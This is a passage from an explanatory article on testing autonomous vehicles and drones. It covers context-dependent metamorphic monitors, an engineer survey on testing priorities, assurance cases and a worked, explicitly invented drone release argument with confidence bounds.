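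The relations also hold only in certain contexts. Mirroring makes sense for a robot that keeps to its lane and has its camera in the middle, but not for a car that is overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side. A monitor for a complete car would have to detect what the car is doing and apply only the relations that fit. If it mistakes overtaking for lane keeping, it will raise a false alarm, and if it mistakes lane keeping for overtaking, it will stop checking when it should continue. The operator should therefore record how long each relation was active, since a week without alarms means little if the relations were inactive for most of it.

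Like any metamorphic test, the monitor also misses consistent mistakes. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in either the original or the mirrored image may still produce exactly opposite steering, which passes the check.

### What a release argument should say

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had five engineers at a long-established carmaker rate twelve questions about testing for importance and urgency. The two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how a car's software architecture affects testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. How to establish that a simulation is credible scored 4.2, and how to reuse safety evidence after updates scored 3.8. The researchers searched the literature for help with the top two questions and selected 17 studies. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios, and one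 addressed completeness. Five people at one company are a small sample, but it is understandable that they find completeness hard to argue, because knowing how to find failures is different from knowing what to conclude when none are found.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and that the performance of opaque components in untested scenarios is unknown. Both problems are good reasons to keep each claim narrow and state its conditions.

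Take an invented release of the delivery drone. Its makers flew 180 randomly drawn formations of obstacles twice each in simulation, with no crashes or violations, which gives a bound of 1.7%. Their claim might read: "With 95% confidence, version 7 crashes or breaks the rotation relation in at most 1.7% of formations." The conditions might be daylight, wind of up to 8 metres per second and no people nearby. The claim is useful to a customer only if several assumptions hold, and each needs its own evidence:

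| Assumption | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formations resemble those on delivery routes | Comparison with logs of 500 deliveries | Service in a new city |
| The real drone passes where the simulated one does | 40 randomly chosen formations flown in reality, with 38 passes | A different camera or motor |
| The suite notices faults | It caught 28 of 35 planted faults | A wider tolerance |
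| Customers receive the version that passed | Release records | Any software update |

Two of the 40 real flights failed, so the figure of 1.7% can't apply to the real drone. Those 40 flights on their own support a bound of only about 15% on its failure rate. Even if all 40 had passed, the bound would have been 7%. Thousands more simulated flights would not help, and the makers would do better to investigate the two failures and fly more real tests.

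It also helps to label each piece of evidence by how realistic the test was. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes levels from 0, for tests of individual components only, to 3, for real-world runs with physical hardware and human interaction. The 1.7% would then carry a lower level than the 15%, so a manager who saw both could not easily quote the 1.7% as if it described real deliveries.

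The makers should decide before release which events will make them reconsider the argument. Some are in the last column of the table. Others may occur in service, such as a crash in conditions the claim covers, or more frequent monitor alarms than during testing. For instance, if the drone starts delivering in a windier city, the makers should withdraw the claim for flights there until they have compared the new routes with the formations they tested.
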